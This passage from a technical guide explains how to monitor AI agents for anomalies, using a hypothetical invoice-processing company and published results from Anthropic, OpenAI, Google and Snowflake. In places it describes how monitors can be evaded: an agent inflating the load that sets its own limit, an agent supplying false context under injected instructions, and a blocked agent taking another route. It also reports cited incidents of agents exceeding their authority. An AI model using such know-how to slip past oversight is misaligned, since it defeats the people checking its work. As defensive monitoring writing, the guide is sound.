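Month-end and other shared conditions account for 3.5 of the extra calls, and the release accounts for the other 2. The estimate doesn't show whether those 2 calls are a useful extra check or a fault, so someone still has to look at what they do.

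The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. The operator can test this on earlier weeks, especially around the previous month-end. Repeating the calculation on days without a release shows how much the difference normally varies. If it usually stays within 0.3 calls, a difference of 2.0 is too large to be noise.

The assumption can fail in several ways. If the agents that moved to version 41 handle longer invoices, month-end may affect them more. If busy conditions multiply the number of calls instead of adding a fixed number, a group that starts at 12 calls will rise further than one that starts at six, so the operator should compare the logarithms of the call counts. The groups can also affect each other: if version 41's extra calls slow the gateway for everyone, the agents on version 40 will retry more often too, and the estimate will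 be too low.

If both versions can run side by side, randomly assigning each invoice to one of them is better still. The two groups of invoices then differ only by chance, so a direct comparison after the release is enough. The agents can still affect each other through a shared gateway.

### How well conditional detectors do in tests

Bindini and colleagues compared several detectors on five public datasets on abalone shells, concrete, electric motors, fish toxicity and yacht hulls. They created anomalies by shifting the behavioural value of 2.4% to 9.7% of the examples without changing the context. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of anomalies in the data.

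| Detector | Abalone | Concrete | Motors | Toxicity | Yachts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score (their method) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Linear regression with a single *S* | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| QCAD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| ROCOD | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Isolation forest without context | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The isolation forest, which treats context and behaviour alike, did much worse than every conditional method except on the yacht dataset, where it roughly matched ROCOD. Plain linear regression, which Bindini and colleagues believe they were the first to include in such a comparison, beat QCAD on three datasets and ROCOD on all five. It is therefore a sensible starting point for the invoice company, and an engineer can write one in an afternoon. The normalcy score uses separate models to estimate the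 mean and the spread, and comes with a measure of its uncertainty, which helps in rare contexts.

Conditional detectors had an advantage in this test because the anomalies were the kind they are designed to detect. The context was always correct, and no anomaly altered it.

Calikus and colleagues tested a wider range of data, with 18 datasets and 15 competing methods. Their method, WisCon, is for operators who don't know which variables to treat as context. With *d* variables there are $2^d-2$ ways to divide them into context and behaviour, or 1,022 for ten variables. WisCon builds a detector for each division and asks an expert to label a small number of examples. It then gives each detector a weight based on its error rate ε on those examples:

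$$I=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

A detector that is wrong 10% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one that is wrong half the time has a weight of zero. WisCon drops detectors with negative weights and averages the rest.

With 20, 60 or 100 labels, WisCon had the best average rank among the methods that learn from labels. With 100, it also ranked above the unsupervised methods. Its lead over the best single-context detectors was not statistically significant across all 18 datasets combined, although it significantly outperformed each of them on at least 12. Those detectors had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the true context or searched for the one that worked best.

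With the labelling strategy that Calikus and colleagues recommend, false alarms do not lower a detector's weight, because examples that turn out to be normal are not counted in ε. This is a drawback for an operator who wants fewer false alarms. Each detector's cut-off is meant only to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, which would still allow 10,000 false alarms a day at the invoice company.

In *Flow-CAD*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their newer conditional detector had the best average rank against 13 competitors on 20 datasets. None of these comparisons shows how such a detector would perform on AI agents. Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue for conditional detection but ran no experiments. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment on a serverless image-recognition program, but it did not test the context-aware detection they propose. The case for using conditional detection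 on agents rests on the arithmetic and on results from other fields.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues also answer the objection that conditional models are too complicated. They say that ignoring context is complicated too, because operators end up adjusting thresholds and retraining by hand whenever conditions change. That seems right for an agent whose load varies every day, but less persuasive for one that runs the same small job every night.

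### Which conditions to adjust for

A variable's correlation with the metric is not a sufficient reason to adjust for it. The operator also needs to know what causes what.

| Role of the condition | Examples for the invoice agent | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the metric and is independent of the agent's faults | Other programs' traffic, the weekday, the length of the invoice | Adjust for it |
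| It affects both the metric and the chance of a real fault | A new model, prompt or tool version | Measure the change, and have a person approve it before it enters the baseline |
| It results from what the agent does | The agent's own traffic, timeouts it causes, tokens, session length | Leave it out of the adjustment and monitor it separately |

New releases are a common cause of changes in an agent's baseline. For example, version 41 of an invoice-processing agent may legitimately add two calls per invoice, but it may also contain a bug that adds five more. If the monitor learns a new baseline from the first day of version 41, it will treat the bug's extra calls as normal.

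A new release can change the share of sessions that are faulty, and therefore how likely an alert is to be real, even if the baseline is correct for the new version. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of faulty sessions and 0.1% of normal ones. If a bad release raises the share of faulty sessions from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the share of alerts that are real rises from 8% to 90%. A release may therefore explain a higher average, but it is also a reason to look more closely at the alerts that remain after the baseline is adjusted.

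Adjusting for a consequence of the agent's behaviour removes part of the evidence that the behaviour is abnormal. For example, a looping session has many tool calls and many tokens. If a detector predicts the number of calls from the number of tokens, its prediction will also be high, and it will not flag the session. This is over-adjustment, and each further variable of this kind makes it worse. A detector that also adjusts for session length, timeouts and errors can miss almost any loop.

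The relation between two such variables can still be useful, as in the earlier example of a session with many tool calls but few tokens. In their work on heating systems, Calikus and colleagues treat heat use as the behaviour and outdoor temperature as the context when looking for a building that uses too much heat in summer. To find a broken valve, they treat heat use as the context for water flow. They conclude that no single choice of context reveals every anomaly. The invoice company could likewise run one detector that checks tokens against invoice length and another that checks tool calls against tokens.

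The context itself can also be abnormal. The probability of a session's context and behaviour together has two parts:

$$p(x,c)=p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

A conditional detector checks only whether behaviour is unusual for its context, not whether the context itself is unusual. If the gateway's load triples at 3 a.m., every session may be normal for that load, but someone should still find out why it tripled. *AD-MERCS* (2023) presents a detector that reports the two cases differently. For unusual behaviour in a normal context, it gives the pattern that the example breaks. For an abnormal context, it describes the whole group of examples in that context.

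The limit for some actions should be the same in every context. For example, sending a supplier's bank details outside the company is just as serious when the servers are busy. Wilkinghoff and colleagues accept that detection without context may be preferable for violations like this because it is simpler.

### When the agent creates the load

Load should have two rows in the table, one for the agent's own traffic and one for other programs' traffic, because the gateway carries both. If the monitor adjusts the agent's limit for total load, a runaway agent can raise its own limit by sending more traffic.

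Suppose other programs use 15% of the gateway's capacity and the invoice agent normally uses 25%, which gives the usual 40%. The agent makes four supplier calls per invoice, so each call per invoice accounts for 6.25% of capacity. If a fault changes the number of calls on every invoice to *x*, the load is

$$u=0.15+0.0625\,x$$

The regression's limit is the predicted mean plus three standard deviations:

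$$10u+3(0.2+2u)=16u+0.6=x+3$$

The limit is always three calls above the number the agent actually makes, so the monitor never raises an alert.

| Supplier calls per invoice | Total load | Limit adjusted for total load | Limit adjusted for other programs' load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 71% | 12 | 7 (alert) |
| 13 | 96% | 16 | 7 (alert) |

The size of the problem depends on the agent's share of the load. Let *k* be the load that one extra call per invoice adds, and *g* the number of calls by which the limit rises for each unit of load. If the limit normally stands *m* calls above the mean, the monitor raises an alert only after an increase of more than

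$$\frac{m}{1-gk}$$

calls. In the example *gk* is exactly 1, so no increase is large enough. If the agent normally used only 5% of the gateway's capacity, *gk* would be 0.2, and an alert would need 3.75 extra calls instead of three. The adjustment does little harm when an agent causes a small part of the load, and a great deal when it is the main user.

The operator can fix this by measuring only the load that the agent did not create. The gateway can count requests separately for each credential, and the operator can then subtract the agent's share and refit the baseline. At 15% outside load the agent normally makes four calls, so the limit stays at 7 and the monitor detects the fault.

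Subtracting the agent's own calls from the measured load can still miss indirect effects. If a runaway agent slows the gateway, other programs time out and repeat their requests, which looks like outside load. Counting only original requests avoids most of this. A measure fixed before the agent starts work, such as the number of invoices received that morning, is safer. A fixed limit on calls per invoice is a backstop in case every measure of load is misleading. The operator should also remove past loops from the baseline data, because they would loosen the limits for busy periods.

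An attack can keep distorting the context after it ends. Nguyen and colleagues sent short bursts of requests to a program that normally answered in 0.28 seconds. A burst of 59 requests a second lasted only 3.9 seconds, but response times rose to nearly 20 seconds and recovered slowly. The number of running copies of the program rose from 20 to 40 and stayed there after the burst, as it might after a legitimate increase in demand. A detector that used the number of copies as context could treat the slow responses as a normal result of higher demand.

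Starting a new copy raised the response time to about 10.5 seconds. A monitor that tracks when copies start can therefore accept a delay just after a start that would otherwise be abnormal. But an attacker can make many copies start by sending a burst of requests, so the monitor should also track how often they start.

### Rare and unfamiliar contexts

Each further condition divides the data into smaller groups. With three levels of load, two versions, ten types of task, month-end or not, and four regions, there are 480 combinations. If a new version handles 1% of sessions, high load affects 10%, and one type of task makes up 2%, only about two sessions a day combine all three, assuming the conditions are independent.

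Calikus and colleagues found that very small groups produced poor models, and they capped the number of groups to prevent this. Another solution is to borrow information from similar contexts. ROCOD, from *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016), combines the average of the most similar examples with a regression over all the data. The regression has more influence when there are few similar examples. A simple formula for the same idea is

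$$\hat{\mu}_c=\frac{n\,\bar{x}_c+m\,f(c)}{n+m}$$

where *n* is the number of past sessions in the context and *m* sets how many sessions the regression is worth. Suppose five sessions in a rare context average 11 calls, the regression predicts seven, and *m* is 20. The estimate is 7.8 calls. After 500 sessions with the same average, it would be about 10.8.

The limits also have to be wider when the history is short. For normally distributed data, the correct range is

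$$\bar{x}_c\pm t\,s_c\sqrt{1+\tfrac1n}$$

where *t* comes from Student's distribution, which allows for error in the estimated spread. To keep the false positive rate of the three-sigma rule, the range has to extend 3.1 standard deviations either way with 100 past sessions, 4.3 with ten, and 10.3 with four. Limits as wide as the last would miss all but the most extreme faults.

If the detector cannot judge a session, it should report this and abstain. Bindini and colleagues tested abstention with the normalcy score, which provides a range of plausible scores for each example. When their detector abstained on the 5% of examples with the widest ranges, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.65 to 0.71 on the abalone data and from 0.88 to 0.95 on the yacht data. Abstaining on the most unusual contexts instead helped less or not at all, so the uncertainty of the score was a better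 guide to when to abstain than the rarity of the context.

Sessions that an agent monitor abstains on still need checking, because an attacker might deliberately use a rare type of task. For the invoice company, abstaining on 5% of sessions would leave 5,000 a day, too many for people to read. These sessions should go to checks that don't need a conditional baseline, such as fixed limits, rules against specific actions, and a query to confirm that the ledger is correct. The company should also track the share of sessions the monitor abstains on, since a sudden rise shows that conditions have changed.

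A completely new context is harder still because, as *Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models* (2019) points out, there is no information about normal behaviour to learn from. A regression will still produce a number, such as the 11 calls that the formula 10*u* predicts at 110% of the gateway's capacity, although an overloaded gateway could cause nearly every request to time out. The monitor should therefore check whether current conditions fall within the range of its training data. If they do not, the best substitute is often to compare the agent's copies with one another, because they all face the same new conditions.

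### Wrong context readings

A conditional baseline depends on accurate context. If the monitor misclassifies 5% of high-load sessions as normal-load, it applies the limit of 7 to 500 high-load sessions a day. About 84% of them exceed that limit, which adds 420 false alarms to the usual 135. If it misclassified about a third of high-load sessions, it would raise as many false alarms as the pooled limit did. The opposite error hides faults, because a normal-load session with nine calls falls below the high-load limit of 15.

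The operator can include the uncertainty in the baseline. If *r* is the reading and *c* the true context,

$$p(x\mid r)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,P(c\mid r)$$

When 5% of high-load sessions have a normal load reading, they make up only about 0.55% of the sessions with that reading. But the limit for those sessions has to rise from 7 to about 10.4, slightly above the pooled limit, to keep the false positive rate at 0.135%. A small error in the context therefore leads to either more false alarms or more missed faults. Adding a second, independent measure of load may help more than using a more sophisticated detector.

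Timing causes many of these errors. Nguyen and colleagues note that response times, the number of running copies and processor use come from different parts of a system, each with its own sampling interval and delay. If the load reading arrives a minute late, every session in the first minute of a busy period gets the wrong limit. The monitor can avoid this by waiting for the reading before it scores the session, provided the payment can wait too. When load rises from normal to high during a session, the monitor should use the load during each call instead of one reading for the whole session.

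When a load reading is missing, the monitor should treat the load as unknown, fall back on fixed limits and peer comparison, and raise a separate alert if the gap lasts. If it recorded the missing reading as zero, it would set the tightest limit and flag many ordinary sessions. If it assumed high load, it would miss real faults for as long as the sensor was down.

The agent should not supply the context used to adjust its baseline. An agent following injected instructions could claim to be doing an annual review of all suppliers, which would make hundreds of look-ups seem normal. The monitor should read the task from the original request and the load from the gateway, and store both where the agent cannot change them.

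## Correlating alerts and deciding which reach a person

A conditional baseline removes many false alarms, but the invoice company will still receive more alerts than its staff can investigate. Alert correlation means joining the alerts and context records that concern the same event, so someone can judge them together. In triage, the company then closes each alert, keeps it for follow-up or escalates it to a person.

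Operators of cloud services have the same problem on a larger scale. At the internet company described in *AlertGuardian* (2026), more than 70% of systems each average at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a research review, explains that a single fault can set off a cascade of alerts because the parts of a system depend on one another.

### From 1,620 alerts to six cases

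Suppose a supplier's API slows down at 9:40. Over the next half hour, 400 invoice sessions use it, and each triggers four alerts: one for its duration, two for its number of tool calls and one for an unusual sequence of actions. Monitors on the gateway and the network add 12 alerts. Another eight come from sessions that did not use this API, for a total of 1,620. The company can work through them in six steps:

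1. Group duplicates. Two rules count the same tool calls, one per session and one per tool, so each pair becomes one alert. This leaves 1,220. *AlertGuardian* describes the same problem, in which engineers write overlapping rules whose alerts differ only in their labels.
2. Join by trace. The three remaining alerts from each of the 400 sessions have the same trace identifier, so they become one item. This leaves 420.
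3. Join by agent identity. Five of the eight other alerts come from copy 7 of the agent, which opened the record of one unrelated supplier in each session. One such look-up might be harmless, but five by the same copy need a common explanation. This leaves 416.
4. Join by dependency and time. The 400 sessions all called the slow API, and their alerts began after its response time rose. Together with the 12 alerts from the gateway and network, they form one incident. This leaves five items.
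5. Attach context, and check whether it explains each session. In 393 of the 400, every extra call repeats a request that timed out. In four, the agent gave up on the API and took bank details from an old e-mail. In the other three, copy 7 again opened an unrelated supplier's record, so these sessions join its group. There are now six cases.
6. Rank the cases and decide what to do with each.

| Case | Sessions | Decision |
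|---|---|---|
| Slow supplier API | 393 | Send one notice to the engineer who deals with the supplier, check that no invoice was paid twice, then close the session alerts |
| Copy 7 opens unrelated suppliers' records | 8 | Escalate, stop copy 7 and hold its payments |
| Bank details taken from old e-mails | 4 | Escalate and hold the payments |
| Three unconnected alerts about long invoices | 3 | Keep, and read them when there is time |

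If the company had closed the whole API incident after the fourth step, it would have dismissed seven sessions that the slow API does not explain.

The company can rank cases by multiplying the probability that each is real by the loss that a prompt response would still prevent. NoDoze, a method covered in *Triage in Software Engineering*, scores alerts by how often similar ones have occurred and spreads the scores through a graph of their causes. Ranking by rarity is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but a forged invoice would rank low if it triggered the same alert as a common fault.

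Time alone is a poor reason to join alerts. With 1,000 ordinary false alarms a day, about 21 occur in any half hour by chance. A rule that joined everything between 9:40 and 10:10 would add them to the API incident, along with alerts from any attack in progress. A five-minute window would include only three or four, but it would split the slow API's alerts into six incidents. The company should also require that joined alerts share a dependency.

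Even a shared dependency may not be the cause. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) presents LOGOS, a triage system that arranges alerts by which ones tend to come before others. When one candidate cause was linked to 30 subsystems, LOGOS marked it as a broad shared dependency instead of an isolated root cause. The paper also shows that the number of alerts can mislead. In one incident, a diagnosis based on the raw alerts wrongly identified an unrelated storage feature as the cause at seven checkpoints, starting six days before the failure, and picked up the real symptom only two hours before the failure.

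### How much a release window changes the odds

A company may see that a timeout preceded every repeated call, but the context for an alert is often less specific. The company may know only that the alert came soon after a release.

Take 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones. Suppose 80% of the false alerts fall within a few hours of a release, because new versions change how the agent works. These release windows also cover a fifth of all sessions, so two of the 10 real alerts fall in them by coincidence. The likelihood ratio compares how common this context is among real and false alerts:

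$$\frac{P(\text{release window}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{release window}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.25$$

Once the company knows about the release, it can update the odds that an alert is real by multiplying them by this ratio. Outside the windows, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

| Alerts | False | Real | Odds of real to false | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
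| In a release window | 800 | 2 | 1 to 400 | 0.25% |
| Outside the windows | 200 | 8 | 1 to 25 | 3.8% |

Closing every alert in the release windows raises precision from about 1% to 3.8% but loses two of the 10 real alerts. An alert in a release window is about four times less likely to be real than the average alert, but it could still be real.

More specific context changes the odds more. Suppose every extra call follows a timeout in 90% of false alerts but only 1% of real ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/90, and the odds that an alert is real fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 9,000. This is why the fifth step examined individual calls instead of accepting the slow API as an explanation.

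The ratio of 0.25 also assumes that releases do not cause real problems. If a faulty release put six of the 10 real alerts in the release windows, the ratio would be 0.75. Closing all alerts in the windows would then lose those six and raise precision only to 2%. If eight of the 10 fell in the windows, the ratio would be 1, so an alert's timing would not help tell whether it was real, and closing the alerts would leave precision at 1%.

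Ten real alerts are too few to estimate the ratio well. If two of the ten fall in the windows, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 56%, which gives a ratio between 0.03 and 0.7.

The company can multiply the ratios for several conditions only if the conditions are independent among real alerts and among false ones. Suppose a release and a busy gateway each have a ratio of 0.25. Multiplying the two gives 1/16, but if the gateway is busy only because of the release, the correct combined ratio is still 0.25. The company would also count a release twice if it applied the release's ratio when its conditional baseline had already allowed for the release.

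### Closing alerts, lowering their priority and making exceptions

Suppressing a class of alerts means closing them automatically, so that no person sees them. Lowering their priority keeps them in the queue, behind alerts that are more likely to be real. A narrow exception suppresses only alerts that match a specific, understood pattern. Here, the exception covers alerts in which version 41's only extra calls are its new check of the invoice amounts. The table assumes that each alert takes ten minutes to read, that readers recognise every real one, and that the exception matches 600 of the false alerts and none of the real ones.

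| Treatment of alerts in release windows | Alerts read | Real alerts found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read them all | 1,010 | 10 | 168 hours |
| Close them all | 208 | 8 | 35 hours |
| Lower their priority | 208 to 1,010 | 8 to 10 | 35 to 168 hours |
| Close only those that match the exception | 410 | 10 | 68 hours |

Lowering an alert's priority works only if someone eventually reads it. If the queue grows every day, the company is in effect suppressing alerts. But staff can still pick out low-priority alerts with a large possible loss, such as those about big payments.

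Reading everything can also make people less attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while an agent asked for permission to run commands. The researchers replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Analysts whose job is to read alerts may do better than programmers who want to get on with their work, but the decline is a good reason to send analysts fewer pointless alerts.

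The company also can't tell whether suppression is safe if no one reads the suppressed alerts. It can read a random 5% of the 802 alerts in the windows, or about 40. If the 802 are one day's alerts, a daily sample will include a real one about every ten days.

An exception should expire when the reason for it no longer applies. For example, an exception for version 41's first week serves no purpose once that version has its own approved baseline, and it may hide later faults. Google Cloud's *Mute findings in Security Command Center* describes two kinds of rule for hiding alerts in its security console. Static rules last until someone changes them, while dynamic rules can have an expiry date but continue indefinitely without one. Google Cloud recommends using only dynamic rules. With these, the console shows an alert again when the rule expires or when the alert changes and no longer matches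 the rule. Hiding an alert doesn't fix the underlying problem, and Google Cloud's *Mute individual findings* explains that the alert stays active until someone resolves it.

Exceptions that people write for convenience tend to be too broad. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. The company counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program.

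A narrow suppression rule specifies the agent, version, tool, pattern of behaviour and dates it covers. For example, *AlertGuardian* traces a nightly surge of alerts to scheduled restarts on one host. Suppressing restart alerts from that host only during the scheduled minutes would remove the surge without hiding unplanned restarts at other times.

### Google's layered detector

Ranking depends on judging thousands of sessions cheaply and a few of them carefully. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection divides this work into three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*:

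1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the traffic and flag unusual sessions.
2. A language model analyses the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in writing.
3. A further analysis examines individual tool calls, including their parameters and the state of the session.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an inventory agent that is asked to show 100 items at a time and calls the listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The agent breaks no explicit rule and produces no errors, but the pattern is unusual. A statistical layer can detect the number of calls, while a language model can assess whether the user's request justifies them.

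Each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so it adds no delay but cannot stop an action. Google runs it alongside a detector for known malicious activity, such as connections to suspicious internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

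The system was in private preview in September 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, shows no change in entries from 19 October to 16 November. Google's documentation gives no error rates. It lists the agent's logs and traces as the system's input but does not mention server load or release schedules. The system checks for infinite loops and repeated retries, among other problems, so a slow supplier API could trigger it unless the trace shows the timeouts clearly. Pogorelec quotes a Google developer blog post in which Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, a Google engineer, says the company is working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic.

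### When two layers make the same mistakes

Suppose the invoice company's first layer has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and its second has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. An alert needs a flag from both. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are the products:

$$\text{recall}=0.95\times0.90=85.5\%,\qquad\text{false positive rate}=0.05\times0.02=0.1\%$$

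But the layers may flag the same harmless sessions. When the supplier API is slow, the statistical layer flags the extra calls, and a language model without information about the API may classify them as a loop. In the worst case, the first layer has already flagged every acceptable session that the second would flag.

| 100,000 sessions, 10 of them abnormal | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
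|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 9.5 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Both layers, independent errors | 8.6 | about 100 | 8% |
| Both layers, fully overlapping false alarms | 8.6 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |

The company should therefore measure the second layer's false positive rate on sessions that the first layer has flagged, since a random sample would give a figure that is far too low. Giving the second layer new evidence, such as the API's response times, reduces the overlap between the two layers' false positives.

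Overlapping misses do no harm in this arrangement, because the second layer never receives a session that the first has missed. They matter when two monitors run in parallel and either can raise an alert. Two monitors that each miss 10% of abnormal sessions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same sessions.

Anthropic has published error rates for both arrangements. In auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

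| | Acceptable actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases | Dangerous actions allowed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the real dangerous actions the first stage caught. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%.

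In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Context led the classifier to dismiss a real problem, as can also happen during a release window. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording that did more good than harm.

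In an independent test, the classifier missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This second-hand figure is not comparable with the 17%, because the scenarios were harder and the agent made many of the risky changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. A total miss rate has to include actions that bypass the monitor.

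In the study with paid testers, Anthropic tested people and the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so their results can be compared directly. The table is calculated from the study's published totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Adding a tester's review to the classifier would have stopped six more commands, leaving 110 that escaped both. If their errors had been independent, the review would have stopped 16 more, leaving about 100.

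These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. The results are better evidence that quick approval is a weak safeguard than that the classifier outperforms a careful analyst.

### What reached people at OpenAI and Snowflake

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of monitoring its internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day, and none of the highest severity from real conversations. Many of the 1,000 came from exercises in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour.

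The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, reads the whole conversation, including the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, so it has far more context than a counter of tool calls. It reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end and gives each suspicious case a category and a severity. Only these cases go to people on OpenAI's safety and security teams.

OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert on fewer than one trajectory in 10,000, few enough to investigate each one properly. But the alert rate does not measure recall. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught every case that employees had separately reported, though employees can report only what they notice. The company says it cannot yet measure confidently how much the monitor misses in real work. It also did not monitor less than 0.1% of its traffic, which could still be thousands of trajectories.

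Snowflake, a data-platform company, reports in *Beyond the Prompt* what reviewers decided about 610 internal agent sessions that its detector had flagged as possible misuse.

| Decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The share of authorised work is close to the 94% of AI-related alerts that Intezer labelled as noise. Even if all the unresolved sessions were real, precision would be only 8%. Snowflake cautions that these results do not measure accuracy in production. It found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace evidence of who had authorised the work.

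Two of Snowflake's rules would also suit the invoice company. First, reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and nobody can overwrite it later. Second, if the model's analysis fails or its output is unreadable, the session stays in the queue, marked as a failure rather than as harmless.

Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a two-stage system in which the second stage receives extra context, such as a user's role and authorised tasks. In one trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security, the system initially found risky activity by every tester, then issued no alerts after taking their authorised scope into account. This removed many false alarms, but the published results do not show whether the system would have detected a tester who went beyond that scope.

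In a second trial with about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, the system flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by ordinary development work that looked like network scanning. The system now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36.

Three language models reviewed every trace to check these trials, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This leaves people fewer traces to review, but it misses any mistake that all three models make, because the models then agree and the case never reaches a person.

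### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

All the monitors in the previous section review sessions after the event, whereas auto mode blocks actions before they happen. The choice depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. If blocking prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

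$$pL>(1-p)B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{B}{B+L}$$

Suppose a diverted payment costs the invoice company $20,000, and wrongly holding a payment costs $10 of staff time. Holding a payment is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.05%. Wrongly stopping the whole agent for an hour might cost $5,000 in delayed work, so stopping it is worthwhile only above 20%. An alert in a release window has a 0.25% probability of harm, which justifies holding the payment but not stopping the agent.

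How much disruption a wrong block causes depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic counts a false alarm as one retry. A person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The invoice company's agents make about 1.2 million tool calls a day, so a false positive rate of 0.4% would mean 4,800 wrong blocks a day. That is tolerable if each leads only to a retry, but handling them would take 800 hours a day if each needed ten minutes of a person's time.

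A blocked agent may also look for a less obvious route to the same result, so the monitor should link the agent's later actions to the block and assess them together.

Reviewing an action afterwards works when the company can still reverse it. If the bank sends payments at five o'clock, a review within 30 minutes can stop most bad ones, but it is too late for an instant transfer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* contrasts two incidents with very different delays. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public government files on 18 June, but the agency received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

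A later review also has more evidence than a blocking monitor. When the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details, the blocking monitor has to decide before it can see the payment and the restoration of the old details. It may also lack facts from outside the session. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a blocking system in which a language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and the company's written rules. Google advises customers to put the facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions. For the invoice agent, these facts would include which changes to bank details the company has approved.

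Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary, and recommends a dry run to review them before enforcing the rules. The system also does not check replies streamed piece by piece, so a customer who relied on blocking alone could miss every harmful call in them.

Some actions need no estimate of probability, because no legitimate task requires them. Auto mode has a category for these, which includes sending secrets outside the company, and the classifier should never approve them whatever the context. The invoice company could divide its agent's actions in a similar way:

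| Action | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a miss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | A retry | Usually small | Allow it, and review unusual sessions later |
| Enter an invoice in the ledger as a draft | A retry | Staff can correct it | Allow it, and check the ledger after the session |
| Change bank details or release a payment | A delay | May be permanent | Hold it if suspicious, and let a person decide |
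| Send bank details outside the company | None, if no task requires it | Permanent | Always block it |

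## Testing the monitor and keeping it accurate

The invoice company needs to know its monitor's error rates to decide which alerts to close and which payments to hold. It has to measure these rates itself, because published figures come from other agents working under other conditions. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools.

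### A crossed test

In a crossed test, the operator runs acceptable sessions and deliberately faulty ones, each under normal and degraded conditions. The company needs copies of the ledger, the bank connection and the supplier's API, so that the tests don't send real payments. It should use the same invoices throughout, so that any difference in the results comes from the fault or the conditions. The faults might include a look-up loop, hidden instructions in an invoice, a diverted payment and a skipped check of bank details.

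| Condition | How to create it |
|---|---|
| High load | Send other traffic through the gateway until it uses 90% of its capacity |
| Added delay | Hold back some of the supplier's replies until the agent's requests time out |
| Packet loss | Drop 1% of the packets between the agent and the supplier's API |
| New release | Run version 41 while the monitor still uses the baseline for version 40 |
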